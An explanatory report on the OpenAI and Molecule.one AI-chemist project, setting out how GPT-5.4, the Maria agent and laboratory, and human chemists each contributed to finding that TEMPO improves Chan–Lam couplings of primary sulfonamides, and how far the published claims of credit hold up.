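# Who did what in the OpenAI and Molecule.one AI chemist: GPT-5.4, Maria, the automated lab and the human chemists

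## The project, its four participants and the reaction they worked on

On 17 June 2026, OpenAI and Molecule.one, a chemistry company based in San Francisco and Warsaw, announced that an AI system had found a way to improve a reaction chemists use to make drug candidates. The system combined GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, with Molecule.one's chemistry agent, Maria AI, and its automated laboratory, Maria Lab. The reaction is a difficult version of the Chan–Lam coupling, which links two molecules through a new carbon–nitrogen bond. Adding TEMPO, a mild oxidant, improved it. OpenAI called the system "near-autonomous" in *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) because human chemists still made important decisions.

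OpenAI says the work took three months, from the first prompt on 4 March to 4 June, when the team shared its results with independent experts. In XYZ's *The race to build the AI scientist*, an article on a Polish news site, Molecule.one's chief executive, Piotr Byrski, said it took two and a half months to get from the first prompt to the breakthrough. Both can be right if the breakthrough came in mid-May and the remaining weeks were spent on checking and writing. The first prompt seems to have come a day before GPT-5.4's public release. When OpenAI launched the model, it said it would retire the previous one in three months, on 5 June, which puts the launch at about 5 March. Early access would explain this, but OpenAI does not address it in its account of the project.

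### The four participants

GPT-5.4 is a general-purpose reasoning model that does not specialise in chemistry. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful outputs, to work through a long internal chain of thought before it answers. Its launch material is mostly about office documents, software and web research. The project used it rather than GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences. GPT-5.4 mainly generated and ranked research proposals inside a harness, which is software that feeds prompts to a model and collects and sorts the outputs.

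Maria AI is an agent, meaning software in which AI models carry out a series of linked steps. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* defines it as a set of chemistry models combined in such a framework. The company's *Research Partnerships* advertises that it can propose experiments, direct the laboratory, analyse the measurements and recommend the next round. Much of this overlaps with what GPT-5.4 did in this project, which has made credit hard to assign. Byrski told XYZ that "our agent" had proposed the ways to solve the problem, but he credited GPT-5.4 with both the topic and the hypothesis when speaking to a trade journalist, Buntz (2026), for *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*. The name is also confusing because Molecule.one uses "Maria" (after Maria Skłodowska-Curie) for the combination of the agent, the laboratory and the company's reaction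 data.

Maria Lab opened in 2022 in Dziekanów Leśny, near Warsaw. It uses simple commercial robots to run reactions in plastic plates with 96 small wells. Molecule.one's *How Did a Startup End Up Running World's Largest Microliter-Scale HTE Reaction Campaign?* (2025) gives its pace as 12,000 reactions a week. The whole project took three months and used 10,080 reactions, or about six days of laboratory time at the advertised pace, so the robots' speed probably didn't determine the schedule.

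The fourth participant is a group of people. Byrski, Paweł Włodarczyk-Pruszyński and Stanisław Jastrzębski founded Molecule.one in 2018, and it has about 30 employees, most of them in Poland. Jastrzębski led the project on the company's side. Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues described the work in *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings*, a preprint, meaning a paper released before a journal has accepted it. It has 22 authors, 19 from Molecule.one and three from OpenAI, and eight of them share first authorship. Neither GPT-5.4 nor Maria is listed as an author. The partnership began through Byrski's acquaintance with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, with whom he had studied.

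### From prompt to preprint

In outline, the work went like this:

1. A prompt sets a broad goal, such as making a known reaction work on more kinds of starting material.
2. Thousands of candidate proposals come back, and a ranking brings the most promising ones to the top.
3. A short list goes to review, new prompts steer the next batch, and the proposing and ranking start again.
4. A proposal that passes review becomes a grid of reaction conditions, and the grid becomes instructions for machines.
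5. The reactions run in plates, and instruments measure what each well contains.
6. The raw signals become estimated yields, and the yields shape a second, narrower round of experiments.
7. A few of the reactions run again by hand in ordinary vials, the results go into a manuscript, and outside experts read it.

Four proposals reached the laboratory. The one about mild oxidants, labelled OAI-M1-03, is so far the only one with a published paper. OpenAI counts two of the others as experimentally proven and one as disproven, though analysis continues. Byrski was more cautious, telling XYZ that one of the four still needed a few more data points.

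Steps 4 to 6 depend on high-throughput experimentation, which means running hundreds or thousands of very small reactions in parallel with different ingredients and settings. Chemists do this because reactions are hard to predict. An additive that helps one pair of molecules may do nothing for the next, so a good result on three pairs could easily be luck. The project combined 12 molecules of one kind with 8 of another, which gives 96 pairs, and ran all of them under 53 sets of conditions in the first campaign (5,088 reactions) and 52 in the second (4,992). At three reactions a day, one chemist working every day would need a little over nine years to do the same. With weekends off, it would take more than a decade, as OpenAI says.

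The method sacrifices precision. Each reaction had a volume of 28.6 microlitres, roughly half a drop of water. Chemists don't isolate and weigh products from volumes that small, so the yields are estimates from detector signals. Effects seen at this scale also sometimes disappear in a larger vessel.

### The chemistry

Yield is the share of the starting material that ends up as the wanted product. If 100 molecules of starting material could give at most 100 molecules of product and only 17 form, the yield is 17%. The rest has either not reacted or turned into something else. Medicinal chemists often need only enough of a compound to test it, so they can accept a modest yield, but a yield of 5% may force them to drop the molecule or look for another route. Rzymkowski and colleagues set a threshold of 30% and counted how many reactions passed it.

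Chan–Lam coupling, which dates from the late 1990s, uses copper to join two molecules. One is usually a boronic acid, in which a carbon atom, typically part of a ring, carries a boron group. The other has a hydrogen atom on nitrogen, oxygen or sulfur. The boron group and the hydrogen leave, and the carbon bonds to the nitrogen, oxygen or sulfur. The reaction tolerates air and moisture, can work at room temperature and needs only cheap copper salts, so it has become popular in drug research.

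Copper starts the cycle in a form called copper(II). By the time it has joined the two partners and released the product, it has gained an electron and become copper(I), which cannot begin the cycle again. An oxidant has to remove that electron, and in most Chan–Lam recipes the oxidant is the oxygen in air. Without an oxidant, each copper atom would soon stop working, and the chemist would have to add far more copper.

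When oxygen restores the copper, it can also leave behind peroxides and similar reactive species that attack the boronic acid. They break its carbon–boron bond and replace the boron with an oxygen atom, a side reaction called oxidative deboronation. The product, a phenol, has a hydrogen on oxygen, so it can itself undergo Chan–Lam coupling with intact boronic acid, using up a second molecule. Chemists usually compensate by adding 1.5 to 3 molecules of boronic acid for every molecule of the other partner, which is wasteful and makes purification harder.

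Primary sulfonamides make these problems worse. They contain a sulfur atom with two oxygens, attached to a nitrogen that carries two hydrogens, and the group is found in anticancer drugs, antimicrobials and diuretics. The sulfur–oxygen unit pulls electrons away from the nitrogen, which makes it slow to form new bonds at the copper, and the boronic acid keeps decomposing in the meantime. The second hydrogen causes another problem. Because it remains on the nitrogen after the first coupling, the nitrogen can couple again and pick up a second ring, a side reaction called double arylation or overarylation.

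TEMPO is a stable radical. Most molecules with an unpaired electron react almost at once with whatever is nearby, but TEMPO can be stored. Chemists knew it mainly for its use with copper and air to turn alcohols into aldehydes. In Chan–Lam chemistry, according to Jastrzębski in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, it was better known as a probe that chemists added to test whether a reaction proceeded through radicals.

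TEMPO was not new to the reaction, though. Patrick Lam, one of the two chemists the coupling is named after, had tried it as an oxidant in the early work, but it only occasionally worked better than oxygen, and air became the standard choice. Rzymkowski and colleagues found only two later studies that deliberately used TEMPO in a Chan–Lam method, neither of them developed for sulfonamides. They therefore claim only the first broad test of TEMPO across many substrates and the first report that it helps primary sulfonamides more than air alone does. The idea came up among GPT-5.4's proposals less directly than the result suggests.

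### The 2025 study behind the starting point

Much of what chemists knew about this coupling in early 2026 came from Abigail Doyle's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Data Science-Driven Discovery of Optimal Conditions and a Condition-Selection Model*, Gandhi, Brown and colleagues (2025) found only 19 sulfonamide examples in 18 earlier papers and patents. To get a fairer sample, they used a clustering algorithm to pick 44 varied sulfonamides, most of them from the drug company Janssen's in-house collection, and built a set of 3,904 small-scale reactions.

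The main screen crossed two boronic acids with four copper catalysts, four solvents and six base options, including no base. About 28% of the reactions gave less than 10% of the wanted product, and one in ten gave more than 10% of the doubly arylated product. The choice of base had a large effect. Inorganic bases such as potassium carbonate worked well in the solvent 1,2-dichloroethane, whereas most Chan–Lam recipes call for organic bases. For larger batches, the group had to adjust the conditions again and settled on potassium tert-butoxide in ethanol with some water. They also trained a neural network to predict good conditions for sulfonamides outside its training data.

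Both the model and the chemists relied on this study. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal* uses it when the proposals switch from ordinary amines to primary sulfonamides, and takes the reasons for the switch from it: few precedents, a weak nitrogen, and a double-arylation problem that a mass spectrometer can measure cleanly. Rzymkowski and colleagues took their baseline conditions from the same study.

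However, they did not copy its best recipe. The condition tables in the Supporting Information to *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings* include potassium carbonate and cesium fluoride, two of the bases that had done well, but the first campaign used dimethylacetamide, dioxane, diglyme and water as solvents, not dichloroethane or ethanol. The project therefore measured the gain from TEMPO against its own oxidant-free reactions. These comparisons cannot show whether TEMPO would also improve on the best conditions from Doyle's laboratory.

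Under the best conditions the project found, TEMPO raised the mean estimated yield from 16.6% to 25.2% and the share of reactions above 30% yield from 15.6% to 37.5%. When chemists repeated the comparison by hand with 14 pairs of starting materials, 11 gave more product with TEMPO than without it.

### The public documents

OpenAI's announcement is the only project document that covers the whole workflow, from prompts to outside review. It is also a company's description of its own product. It lists the human contributions in some detail, but mostly attributes work to "humans" or "the system" without giving names or hours.

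The preprint, by contrast, is precise about reagents, temperatures and yields, but its text mentions neither GPT-5.4 nor Maria. Rzymkowski and colleagues introduce the idea by writing "We therefore asked whether mild redox additives could improve the balance" between useful copper turnover and decomposition. This is standard wording for a chemistry paper, but anyone who had only the preprint would think a human came up with the hypothesis. The preprint also doesn't break down which author did what, so although it is good evidence of what happened in the experiments, it provides almost no evidence of who decided on them.

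The Supporting Information, which has no separate list of authors, is the best source on the physical work. It gives the laboratory procedures in detail, including the model of the pipetting robot and the weight of material added to each vial by hand. Two entries are blank because the team kept confidential how it predicts a product's light absorption and how it converts that into a yield. Those calculations belong to the data processing that OpenAI credits to Maria AI, so outsiders can check the agent's work less thoroughly than the robots' work.

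The main evidence for the ideas themselves is the rewritten reasoning trace, which OpenAI published without a byline. Jastrzębski calls it abridged and puts its length at 9,574 words. The trace divides the work into three phases and can show the order in which ideas came up. It also marks where chemists redirected the work with a steering prompt, an instruction that directs the next round of proposals. However, it describes these prompts only briefly, and because it is a rewrite, its wording is weak evidence for what GPT-5.4 produced at any given moment.

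The remaining accounts came later, from Molecule.one's founders. In his essay, Jastrzębski explains how the phases worked and is frank about weak spots in the model's chemical reasoning. Byrski went through the jobs one at a time in his answers to Buntz and said that humans wrote the manuscript, which OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention. He also said the company had no plan to release the raw data from the 10,080 reactions, so outside chemists can use the condition tables and averages to repeat the experiments but cannot redo the analysis.

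## How GPT-5.4 generated, ranked and refined the proposals

The proposal that led to TEMPO went through three rounds of writing, ranking and human review before it reached the laboratory. In OpenAI's reasoning trace, it begins as a plan for a greener Chan–Lam coupling, then shifts to boric acid. It shifts to oxidants only after chemists ask GPT-5.4 to explore different reaction conditions. TEMPO appears in the plans partway through, disappears, and returns near the end.

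### Prompts, ranking and selection

People wrote the prompts, which in OpenAI's general form asked GPT-5.4 whether a broad strategy, X, could help with a type of reaction, Y. For instance, X might be a cheaper solvent and Y the Chan–Lam coupling. OpenAI has not published a complete prompt. Its one example, "increasing substrate scope for Chan–Lam coupling", names a reaction and a goal (making the reaction work on more kinds of starting material) but no strategy. OpenAI's announcement instead describes the goal as improving the coupling for process chemistry, which develops methods for making compounds in bulk. Jastrzębski also describes it as large-scale manufacturing. The trace opens with concerns that fit this version, such as using less copper and avoiding solvents that evaporate.

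The prompts left the chemistry open, but they probably also described the laboratory that the plans had to fit. From the end of phase 1 onwards, every plan in the trace has a first round of 5,000 reactions (500 substrate pairs under ten conditions) and a second round of 4,800. GPT-5.4 is unlikely to have chosen the same totals every time by itself, so a prompt or the harness probably set them. Most of the plans also give the concentration of each stock solution and volumes down to half a microlitre. According to Jastrzębski, the model took account of Maria's dosing, solubility and measurement limits and abandoned some ideas because they looked awkward to run.

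Maria AI's role at this stage is less clear. Byrski told Buntz that "scientists using Maria wrote the prompts," and OpenAI uses almost the same words. This could mean that the agent helped draft the prompts, or only that the writers worked at Molecule.one.

The harness collected thousands of proposals, which GPT-5.4 then ranked on criteria including novelty and tractability (roughly, whether the laboratory could test the idea and get a clear answer). OpenAI says that people also designed the grading prompts, so the model was applying standards set by people. Neither company has published those prompts, the scores or the length of the short list.

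It is hard for a reaction to be both novel and tractable. One with many precedents is easy to plan but leaves little to discover, while one with no precedents may fail for reasons nobody can identify. OpenAI's trace shows GPT-5.4 rejecting some ideas as too familiar and others as too poorly supported. It decided against another general search for good sulfonamide conditions because Doyle's laboratory had already done one. It gave up on using amino acids to stabilise the copper because its literature searches found too little support.

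GPT-5.4 ranked its own proposals, so if it missed an earlier paper when writing one, it might miss the same paper when judging the proposal's novelty. Byrski told Buntz that, for the published result, Molecule.one did a separate search with tools such as CAS SciFinder, a database of the chemical literature.

Chemists read the short list at the end of each phase. They carried a few proposals forward and added suggestions, which shaped the next prompts. Eventually they chose four proposals for the laboratory. OpenAI says the chemists found the one about oxidants "both surprising and interesting" but doesn't explain why they chose the other three. OpenAI also considers this selection a safety measure, because no proposal could reach the robots without a chemist's approval.

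### What happened to the four proposals

OpenAI says laboratory results supported OAI-M1-02, OAI-M1-03 and OAI-M1-04 and disproved OAI-M1-01. It has not said what the other three proposals were about, or whether they concerned the Chan–Lam coupling. Byrski told XYZ that the four hypotheses addressed different scientific problems and that one was still undisclosed.

No results from the other three seem to have followed. At the end of November 2026, Molecule.one's website listed no papers that were recognisably about them. The newest discovery listed there, a method for making carbon-linked molecules in a single vessel, came from a separate project with Google's Gemini 4.

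Three successes out of four would be a very good rate for new ideas in chemistry, but it reflects the chemists' judgement as well as the model's, because they picked these four from the top of a list of thousands. OpenAI hasn't explained what it means by "experimentally proven". OAI-M1-03 is the only proposal with enough published material to show where the idea came from.

### Phase 1: green solvents, boric acid and sulfonamides

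GPT-5.4 started with a manufacturing problem. According to OpenAI's trace, the target was a Chan–Lam method that used little copper and no added ligands, with air as the oxidant and a solvent that contained water or did not evaporate easily. Ligands are molecules that bind to the copper and change how it behaves.

The early favourite was a deep eutectic solvent, a mixture of substances that melts at a much lower temperature than any of them does alone. Chemists had already run the coupling in one made from choline acetate and urea, but they had needed a strong base, careful drying and 20 mol% copper, which is one copper atom for every five molecules of the limiting starting material. Several of the more difficult amines had also given weak or moderate yields. GPT-5.4 therefore changed the goal from using a green solvent to running the reaction with little copper and no base.

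A computational study then suggested that boric acid, a by-product of the reaction, might stabilise the copper and let the reaction run without a base. The boric acid forms during transmetalation, when the boronic acid passes its carbon group to the copper. GPT-5.4 drew up a plan to add boric acid deliberately and test it on 50 boronic acids and 10 ordinary amines.

At this stage GPT-5.4 had set sulfonamides aside because they seemed "likely to complicate product assignment", meaning it might be hard to tell which product had formed.

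It reversed this decision when it reviewed the plan, because base-free couplings of ordinary amines already existed and even a successful experiment would have added little. Primary sulfonamides had few precedents and well-documented problems. Double arylation, previously a complication, had also become an advantage, because the second ring makes the product heavier and a mass spectrometer can measure it separately.

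Two more plans followed. The last, which ended the phase, was designed to test whether boric acid and fluoride would work better together than separately, at 1 mol% copper, in a mixture of water and propylene carbonate, a solvent that evaporates slowly. GPT-5.4 also corrected a flaw in its own design. The design was meant to test the effect of having the sulfonamide, rather than the boronic acid, in excess, but the first version varied only the amount of boronic acid. The corrected version swapped the two concentrations, 20 and 30 millimolar, and kept the total constant.

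None of the phase 1 plans adds TEMPO or any other oxidant; all of them use air as the oxidant. The only hint of what came later is a remark that boric acid might help copper return to its active form, copper(II).

### Phase 2: nine plans, three of them with TEMPO

Chemists then read the highest-ranked proposals and wrote the first steering prompt. According to OpenAI's one-sentence summary, they wanted to keep the substrates the same but have the model "explore different reaction conditions". This made the choice of sulfonamides permanent and moved the search away from boric acid. As far as the summary shows, the chemists did not mention oxidants. GPT-5.4 listed them as an option alongside ligands, other copper sources, light and electricity.

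It went on to produce nine plans, each with ten conditions in the first round.

| Plan | What it mainly tested | Oxidants added in the first round | Conditions with TEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Six ligands | Di-tert-butyl peroxide, TEMPO | 1 |
| 2 | Copper salts, with and without acetate | None | 0 |
| 3 | Five ligands | tert-Butyl hydroperoxide | 0 |
| 4 | Seven oxidants | Three peroxides, persulfate, Oxone, benzoquinone, TEMPO | 1 |
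| 5 | Diols, which bind boronic acids reversibly | None | 0 |
| 6 | Ligands that grip copper at two or three points | Benzoquinone | 0 |
| 7 | Bases and their positive ions | None | 0 |
| 8 | Four ligands, each with and without TEMPO | TEMPO | 4 |
| 9 | Six oxidants at low copper | NMO, benzoquinone, Selectfluor, hydrogen peroxide, Oxone, persulfate | 0 |

TEMPO first appears in plan 1, where GPT-5.4 calls it "an uncertain mechanistic probe, not an assumed promoter". TEMPO captures free radicals, so it would slow the coupling down if the reaction depended on them. It can also exchange electrons with copper, so it might speed the reaction up if the slow step were returning copper to its active form. Either result would be informative, and GPT-5.4 favoured neither.

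GPT-5.4 came close to the eventual proposal while preparing plan 3. It reasoned that with so little copper present, the return to copper(II) might limit the reaction, and a substance that passes electrons along might help. Copper and TEMPO-like compounds were already known to work together in air. But GPT-5.4 judged the direct precedent for TEMPO in a Chan–Lam coupling weak and went back to ligands.

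GPT-5.4 had kept adding peroxides to its ligand experiments as a check, and it concluded that the choice of oxidant deserved a separate study, which became plan 4. An oxidant might restore the copper, generate radicals or destroy the boronic acid, and a higher yield alone would not show which had happened. GPT-5.4 therefore planned to measure side products as well, such as a phenol, which would indicate that the oxidant was attacking the boronic acid. The planned second round would have continued with the best peroxide, the best inorganic oxidant and benzoquinone, but not TEMPO.

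TEMPO had its largest role in plan 8. GPT-5.4 proposed testing four ligands with and without it, then comparing it with benzoquinone, which can also restore copper to its active form. If both raised the yield, the copper was probably returning to that form too slowly. If benzoquinone raised the yield but TEMPO lowered it, radicals were probably involved. By this point the searches had also turned up an older Chan–Lam reaction that used copper acetate and TEMPO. The trace does not include the names of the chemists who reported it, but the description fits the early work by Patrick Lam that Rzymkowski and colleagues cite.

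Plan 9, the last of the phase, left out TEMPO. GPT-5.4 rejected another study of ligands and radical mediators because it would overlap with earlier plans. Instead, it asked whether air restored the copper fast enough when there was only one copper atom for every hundred sulfonamide molecules, which it considered a cleaner question. If air was too slow, a mild oxidant should rescue the reaction, and GPT-5.4 named two candidates, benzoquinone and NMO (N-methylmorpholine N-oxide).

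TEMPO is unlikely to have been lost when the trace was shortened. Plan 9 has two reference conditions with more copper, one low-copper reaction in air, six added oxidants, and a repeat of NMO in another solvent. These add up to ten, with no gap where TEMPO might have been.

### Phase 3: TEMPO returns

After the second review, the chemists asked for smaller changes. According to OpenAI, they wanted the model to keep "the backbone structure of the plan" and refine minor design choices. The first new version kept the six oxidants from plan 9.

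Much of the work in this phase was about making the comparisons fair. Some oxidants would arrive dissolved in water and others in dimethyl sulfoxide (DMSO), a common organic solvent, so a better yield might come from the solvent rather than the oxidant. GPT-5.4 gave every low-copper reaction the same sequence of additions and reserved one of them to balance the solvents. A well that received an oxidant in water also received extra DMSO, and vice versa. The volumes add up to 50 microlitres, and the mixture stays close to 62% DMSO and 38% water.

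GPT-5.4 brought TEMPO back when it looked for redundancy among the oxidants. Hydrogen peroxide, Oxone and persulfate were all harsh oxidants for comparison with the mild ones, and the first two also caused problems with gas or salt. GPT-5.4 replaced those two with tert-butyl hydroperoxide and TEMPO. It cited work by Walker and colleagues, who had shown that a mediator, a molecule that carries electrons to or from a catalyst, could restore copper quickly and improve a Chan–Lam reaction. This made TEMPO worth testing, but GPT-5.4 did not predict the same effect. In a later passage, TEMPO "remains only a probe, not an assumed equivalent of that mediator".

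The dose also suggests that GPT-5.4 proposed TEMPO for a limited role. It set most of the oxidants at one equivalent, or one molecule for each molecule of sulfonamide, but TEMPO at 0.2 equivalents, with air present. The lower dose would make sense for a mediator, because air could regenerate it after each use. The final plan in the trace does not give a new dose. The first laboratory campaign used a full equivalent of TEMPO, and Rzymkowski and colleagues found that yields generally rose with the dose, up to two equivalents. An experiment at GPT-5.4's original dose might therefore have shown a smaller effect.

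The final hypothesis was still the one from phase 2. For some substrate pairs at low copper, air restores the catalyst too slowly, and a mild oxidant should help. The ten conditions were:

- 20 mol% copper in air, with lutidine (an organic base)
- 20 mol% copper in air, with cesium fluoride
- 1 mol% copper in air, with cesium fluoride
- 2 mol% copper in air, with cesium fluoride
- six more reactions with 1 mol% copper and cesium fluoride, each with a different additive: NMO, benzoquinone, Selectfluor, tert-butyl hydroperoxide, persulfate or TEMPO

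The third condition is the main control because it matches the six oxidant reactions except for the oxidant. The fourth, which GPT-5.4 added late in phase 3, tests whether doubling the copper works as well as adding an oxidant. If it did, the reaction might just have been short of catalyst. The two conditions with 20 mol% copper show how the reaction performs with plenty of catalyst.

GPT-5.4 also set out in advance how to read the results. To support the hypothesis, a mild oxidant had to outperform the third condition and produce fewer side products than the peroxide or persulfate. If none of the oxidants helped, the slow step was probably elsewhere, for example in the transfer of the carbon group from boron to copper.

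The proposed second round would test 300 informative pairs under 16 conditions. Nine conditions would test three amounts of copper, each with air, the best mild oxidant and the best harsh oxidant. The other seven would test another solvent, more fluoride, a different solvent mixture and half the dose of the mild oxidant. The laboratory eventually tested fewer pairs under many more conditions.

### What GPT-5.4 chose and what it predicted

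Byrski told Buntz that GPT-5.4 had proposed the research topic, primary sulfonamide Chan–Lam coupling. But people chose Chan–Lam coupling. The prompts named the reaction class, and Jastrzębski writes that "we set the goal". Only the choice of sulfonamides could be GPT-5.4's own.

The system may also have influenced which reaction the project pursued. OpenAI says the aim was to improve "one of several important reaction classes". If the thousands of proposals covered several reactions, GPT-5.4's ranking helped determine which of those reactions the chemists saw. People still wrote the list of reactions and made the final choice.

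OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.4 "independently identified" primary sulfonamides is better supported. The model switched to them in phase 1, before the first steering prompt, and the trace records no human suggestion between the opening prompt and the switch.

Still, "independently" needs qualification. Gandhi and colleagues had described primary sulfonamides as a challenge for this kind of coupling, and GPT-5.4 relied on their paper. The full opening prompt is unavailable, and a request to widen the range of starting materials would steer any chemist towards difficult ones. The published trace also follows a proposal that chemists liked. Others among the thousands of proposals may have used ordinary amines or something else, and nobody outside the project knows how often sulfonamides came up. The model found the subject in the literature, and the chemists judged it a good one and settled on it.

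The weakest claim is that GPT-5.4 predicted TEMPO would help. Byrski described the hypothesis to Buntz as "TEMPO-like mild oxidants will help with yield and side products". Rzymkowski and colleagues make a milder claim in the preprint, calling TEMPO "a promising candidate". Both descriptions go further than GPT-5.4's trace, which contains repeated statements that TEMPO might either help or inhibit the reaction. OpenAI's announcement is closer to the trace, saying that mild oxidants "could improve the reaction".

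GPT-5.4 predicted that a mild oxidant might help, and TEMPO is one, but the two it named in phase 2 were NMO and benzoquinone. In the first campaign, NMO made little difference and benzoquinone reduced the yield. GPT-5.4 hypothesized that a mild oxidant could help by restoring copper, whereas Rzymkowski and colleagues think TEMPO may work partly by protecting the boronic acid. They have not established the mechanism.

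An expert commentary in XYZ compares the TEMPO proposal to Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised professional players. Both were surprising, but AlphaGo used its turn on a move it had evaluated as strong, while GPT-5.4 included TEMPO in one of ten conditions and left it to the experiment to show whether it would help.

GPT-5.4 still contributed by connecting TEMPO with the problem of restoring copper, putting it next to suitable controls, and stating what result would count as success. No published document shows a chemist suggesting TEMPO, and OpenAI's summaries of the two steering prompts don't mention it. On the available evidence, the idea of including TEMPO came from the model, and laboratory experiments then showed that it worked.

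### Jastrzębski's reading of the trace

Jastrzębski largely agrees that the model did not foresee the result. He writes that the system was "initially doubtful" about TEMPO, and he calls the discovery "engineered serendipity", meaning that a laboratory that can run thousands of reactions has room to test unlikely ideas, and sometimes one of them works. He thinks that with fewer experiments available, the model would probably have given TEMPO a low priority and the discovery would not have happened.

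The trace supports part of this. TEMPO was marginal enough that GPT-5.4 left it out of plan 9, which had room for only six oxidants. But the choice was limited by how GPT-5.4 divided the laboratory's capacity, not by the number of reactions. Its plans used most of that capacity on 500 substrate pairs and allowed only ten conditions. A chemist could test six oxidants on one pair by hand in a few days.

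The scale probably mattered more for seeing the effect than for deciding to include TEMPO. TEMPO helps many pairs but not all, and most of the yields are low, so a small experiment could easily have missed the pattern. This may have happened in the early work by Lam, which, as Rzymkowski and colleagues point out, covered only a few examples of each type of molecule.

Jastrzębski also credits the model with combining ideas from different fields, namely TEMPO's use in related oxidations and its role as a probe in Chan–Lam chemistry. This is plausible, because the trace cites copper–TEMPO chemistry from outside the field. But it also cites the older reaction that used TEMPO in a Chan–Lam coupling, so the model had a direct precedent as well as an analogy.

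He writes that GPT-5.4 produced plausible explanations of how the reaction might work, but that the reasoning is "sometimes unclear or simplistic". He considers this an obstacle to more important discoveries but gives no examples.

The trace contains at least two candidates. One is GPT-5.4's early decision to avoid sulfonamides. The later discussion implies that it avoided them because it was worried about double arylation. But the "ordinary" amines in its first plan included anilines and primary alkyl amines, which also have two hydrogens on the nitrogen. The same objection applied to those amines, but GPT-5.4 used it only against sulfonamides.

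The other concerns the solvent, DMSO. In phase 3, GPT-5.4 removed hydrogen peroxide partly because it could oxidise DMSO, but then kept DMSO as the main solvent for persulfate, Selectfluor and tert-butyl hydroperoxide, which are all strong oxidants. Human chemists later worried about this kind of reaction, and OpenAI describes the chemists' removal of DMSO as their largest correction to the plan.

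The amounts of copper, fluoride and TEMPO in the proposals match the stated volumes and concentrations, and the controls become more precise from one version to the next. Judging from the published text, GPT-5.4 seems better at designing a fair comparison than at predicting how the chemicals would interact.

### What a rewritten trace cannot prove

All of this depends on a document prepared afterwards, which OpenAI calls a "rewritten summary". OpenAI does not say whether a person or a model rewrote it. It has posted two versions, one with the heading "Peamble" and one that corrects it to "Preamble". The texts differ in length by one character, which the missing letter would explain, so OpenAI does not seem to have revised the substance.

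Whoever rewrote the trace already knew the outcome. The opening paragraph describes OAI-M1-03 as a proposal to add "oxidants such as TEMPO", although TEMPO was only one of six additives in the final plan and GPT-5.4 showed no particular confidence in it. Knowing the outcome could also have affected which passages were kept. Readers cannot tell whether TEMPO came up more or less often in the raw output than in the summary.

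The passages that make the model's foresight look less impressive are probably more reliable, because OpenAI had an obvious interest in presenting TEMPO as a bold prediction. An editor trying to make the model look good would probably have cut the parts where GPT-5.4 expresses doubt about TEMPO, leaves it out and brings it back as a probe, but OpenAI published them.

The order of events is less certain. The trace reads like one continuous line of thought, with an occasional "I", but the harness produced thousands of proposals. OpenAI says that chemists reviewed the highest-ranked "samples" and carried several proposals forward. The nine plans of phase 2 may therefore have been separate proposals that an editor arranged in sequence. In some passages, GPT-5.4 rejects ideas because they overlap with another "study", which suggests that it was filling out a collection rather than improving a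 single plan. If so, TEMPO appeared in some proposals and not in others, rather than dropping out and returning, and the chemists happened to advance one without it.

Another gap is that the steering prompts are published only as a one-sentence summary, which doesn't show whether the chemists attached comments, examples or a list of reagents they had in stock. This matters most at the start of phase 3, just before TEMPO came back. The request to polish small details does not sound like a hint, but a hint could be missing from the summary. The summary also gives no dates, so how long the chemists spent on each review is unknown.

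OpenAI has published neither the proposal that the chemists approved nor the prompts that led to it. The raw text would show who mentioned TEMPO first, at what dose, and how prominently it featured in that proposal. Even then, the model's written reasoning would not necessarily show what produced its answer.

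## How Maria turned the plan into experiments

GPT-5.4's last published plan includes 50 boronic acids and 10 primary sulfonamides but doesn't name any of them. Before a robot could run it, a person or a program had to pick molecules that suppliers sell, decide what to dissolve in what, and work out how much of each solution to put in each well. OpenAI says Maria AI did this work when it "translated selected high-level plans into detailed lab instructions", with small corrections by chemists. Nearly every number changed between the plan and the first campaign, and OpenAI attributes only one of those changes to a specific person or system.

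### Where Maria came from

Molecule.one started out in software. According to Сизов (2026), in *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, Byrski and Włodarczyk-Pruszyński met at medical school and wanted to apply machine learning to chemistry. They lacked experience in the field, and an acquaintance introduced them to Jastrzębski. One of the company's main products was software for retrosynthesis, which means working backwards from a desired molecule to ingredients a chemist can buy. Such programs often propose steps that look plausible but fail in the lab. Molecule.one calls these hallucinations, and in June 2025 it won a $1 million industry prize with a system designed to avoid them.

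A program needs examples of failed reactions to rule out steps that will fail, but chemists rarely publish such examples. Sadowski, Sztukiewicz and colleagues write in *Scaling High-Throughput Experimentation Unlocks Robust Reaction-Outcome Prediction* that organic chemistry in general lacks the large, unbiased datasets that structural biology has. Molecule.one decided in about 2022 to produce the data itself, and had run more than 300,000 reactions by October 2025. Its *Autonomous chemistry AI research with Maria™* now gives the total as 400,000 reactions and 40 million data points. Byrski told TechCrunch that the company had built the laboratory for AI models to use, an idea that sounded very strange four years earlier.

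Maria seems to be newer than the laboratory and the data. Molecule.one's October 2025 history of the laboratory covers the robots, models and reactions at some length, but the name Maria never appears in it. The company's website now describes the dataset as "generated at Maria AI's direction", but according to the 2025 history, people made the main decisions, including which building blocks to cover and how many sets of conditions to use.

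### What a specialised system may add

A general language model learns chemistry mostly from what people have written. Maria's models have also learned from measured reactions, including failed ones, so they might be better at predicting whether a given pair of molecules will react.

Molecule.one tested this in 2024 on the Suzuki coupling, which joins two carbon atoms and, like the Chan–Lam coupling, uses boronic acids. Three PhD-level organic chemists and the company's models predicted which of 100 reactions would give a yield above 10%. Of the half that the chemists rated most likely to succeed, 60% worked, compared with 87.1% of the half that the models rated highest and 50% for a random choice. The training data contained none of the building blocks in the test, so the models could not rely on having seen them before.

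Molecule.one ran this test on its own product. The 87.1% figure is odd because no whole number of successes out of 50 (half of 100) gives that percentage. It may be an average over several models or runs, but the company doesn't explain it.

Even if the models predict well, their training data may not have helped much with TEMPO. The company built its dataset from a very wide range of molecules under "only a few sets of conditions". Such data helps predict which molecules will couple under a standard recipe. The OAI-M1-03 project instead tested whether an unusual additive would improve a recipe, using only 96 pairs. None of the project's documents mentions a prediction by Maria about TEMPO or any other condition in the grid.

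### What Molecule.one keeps private

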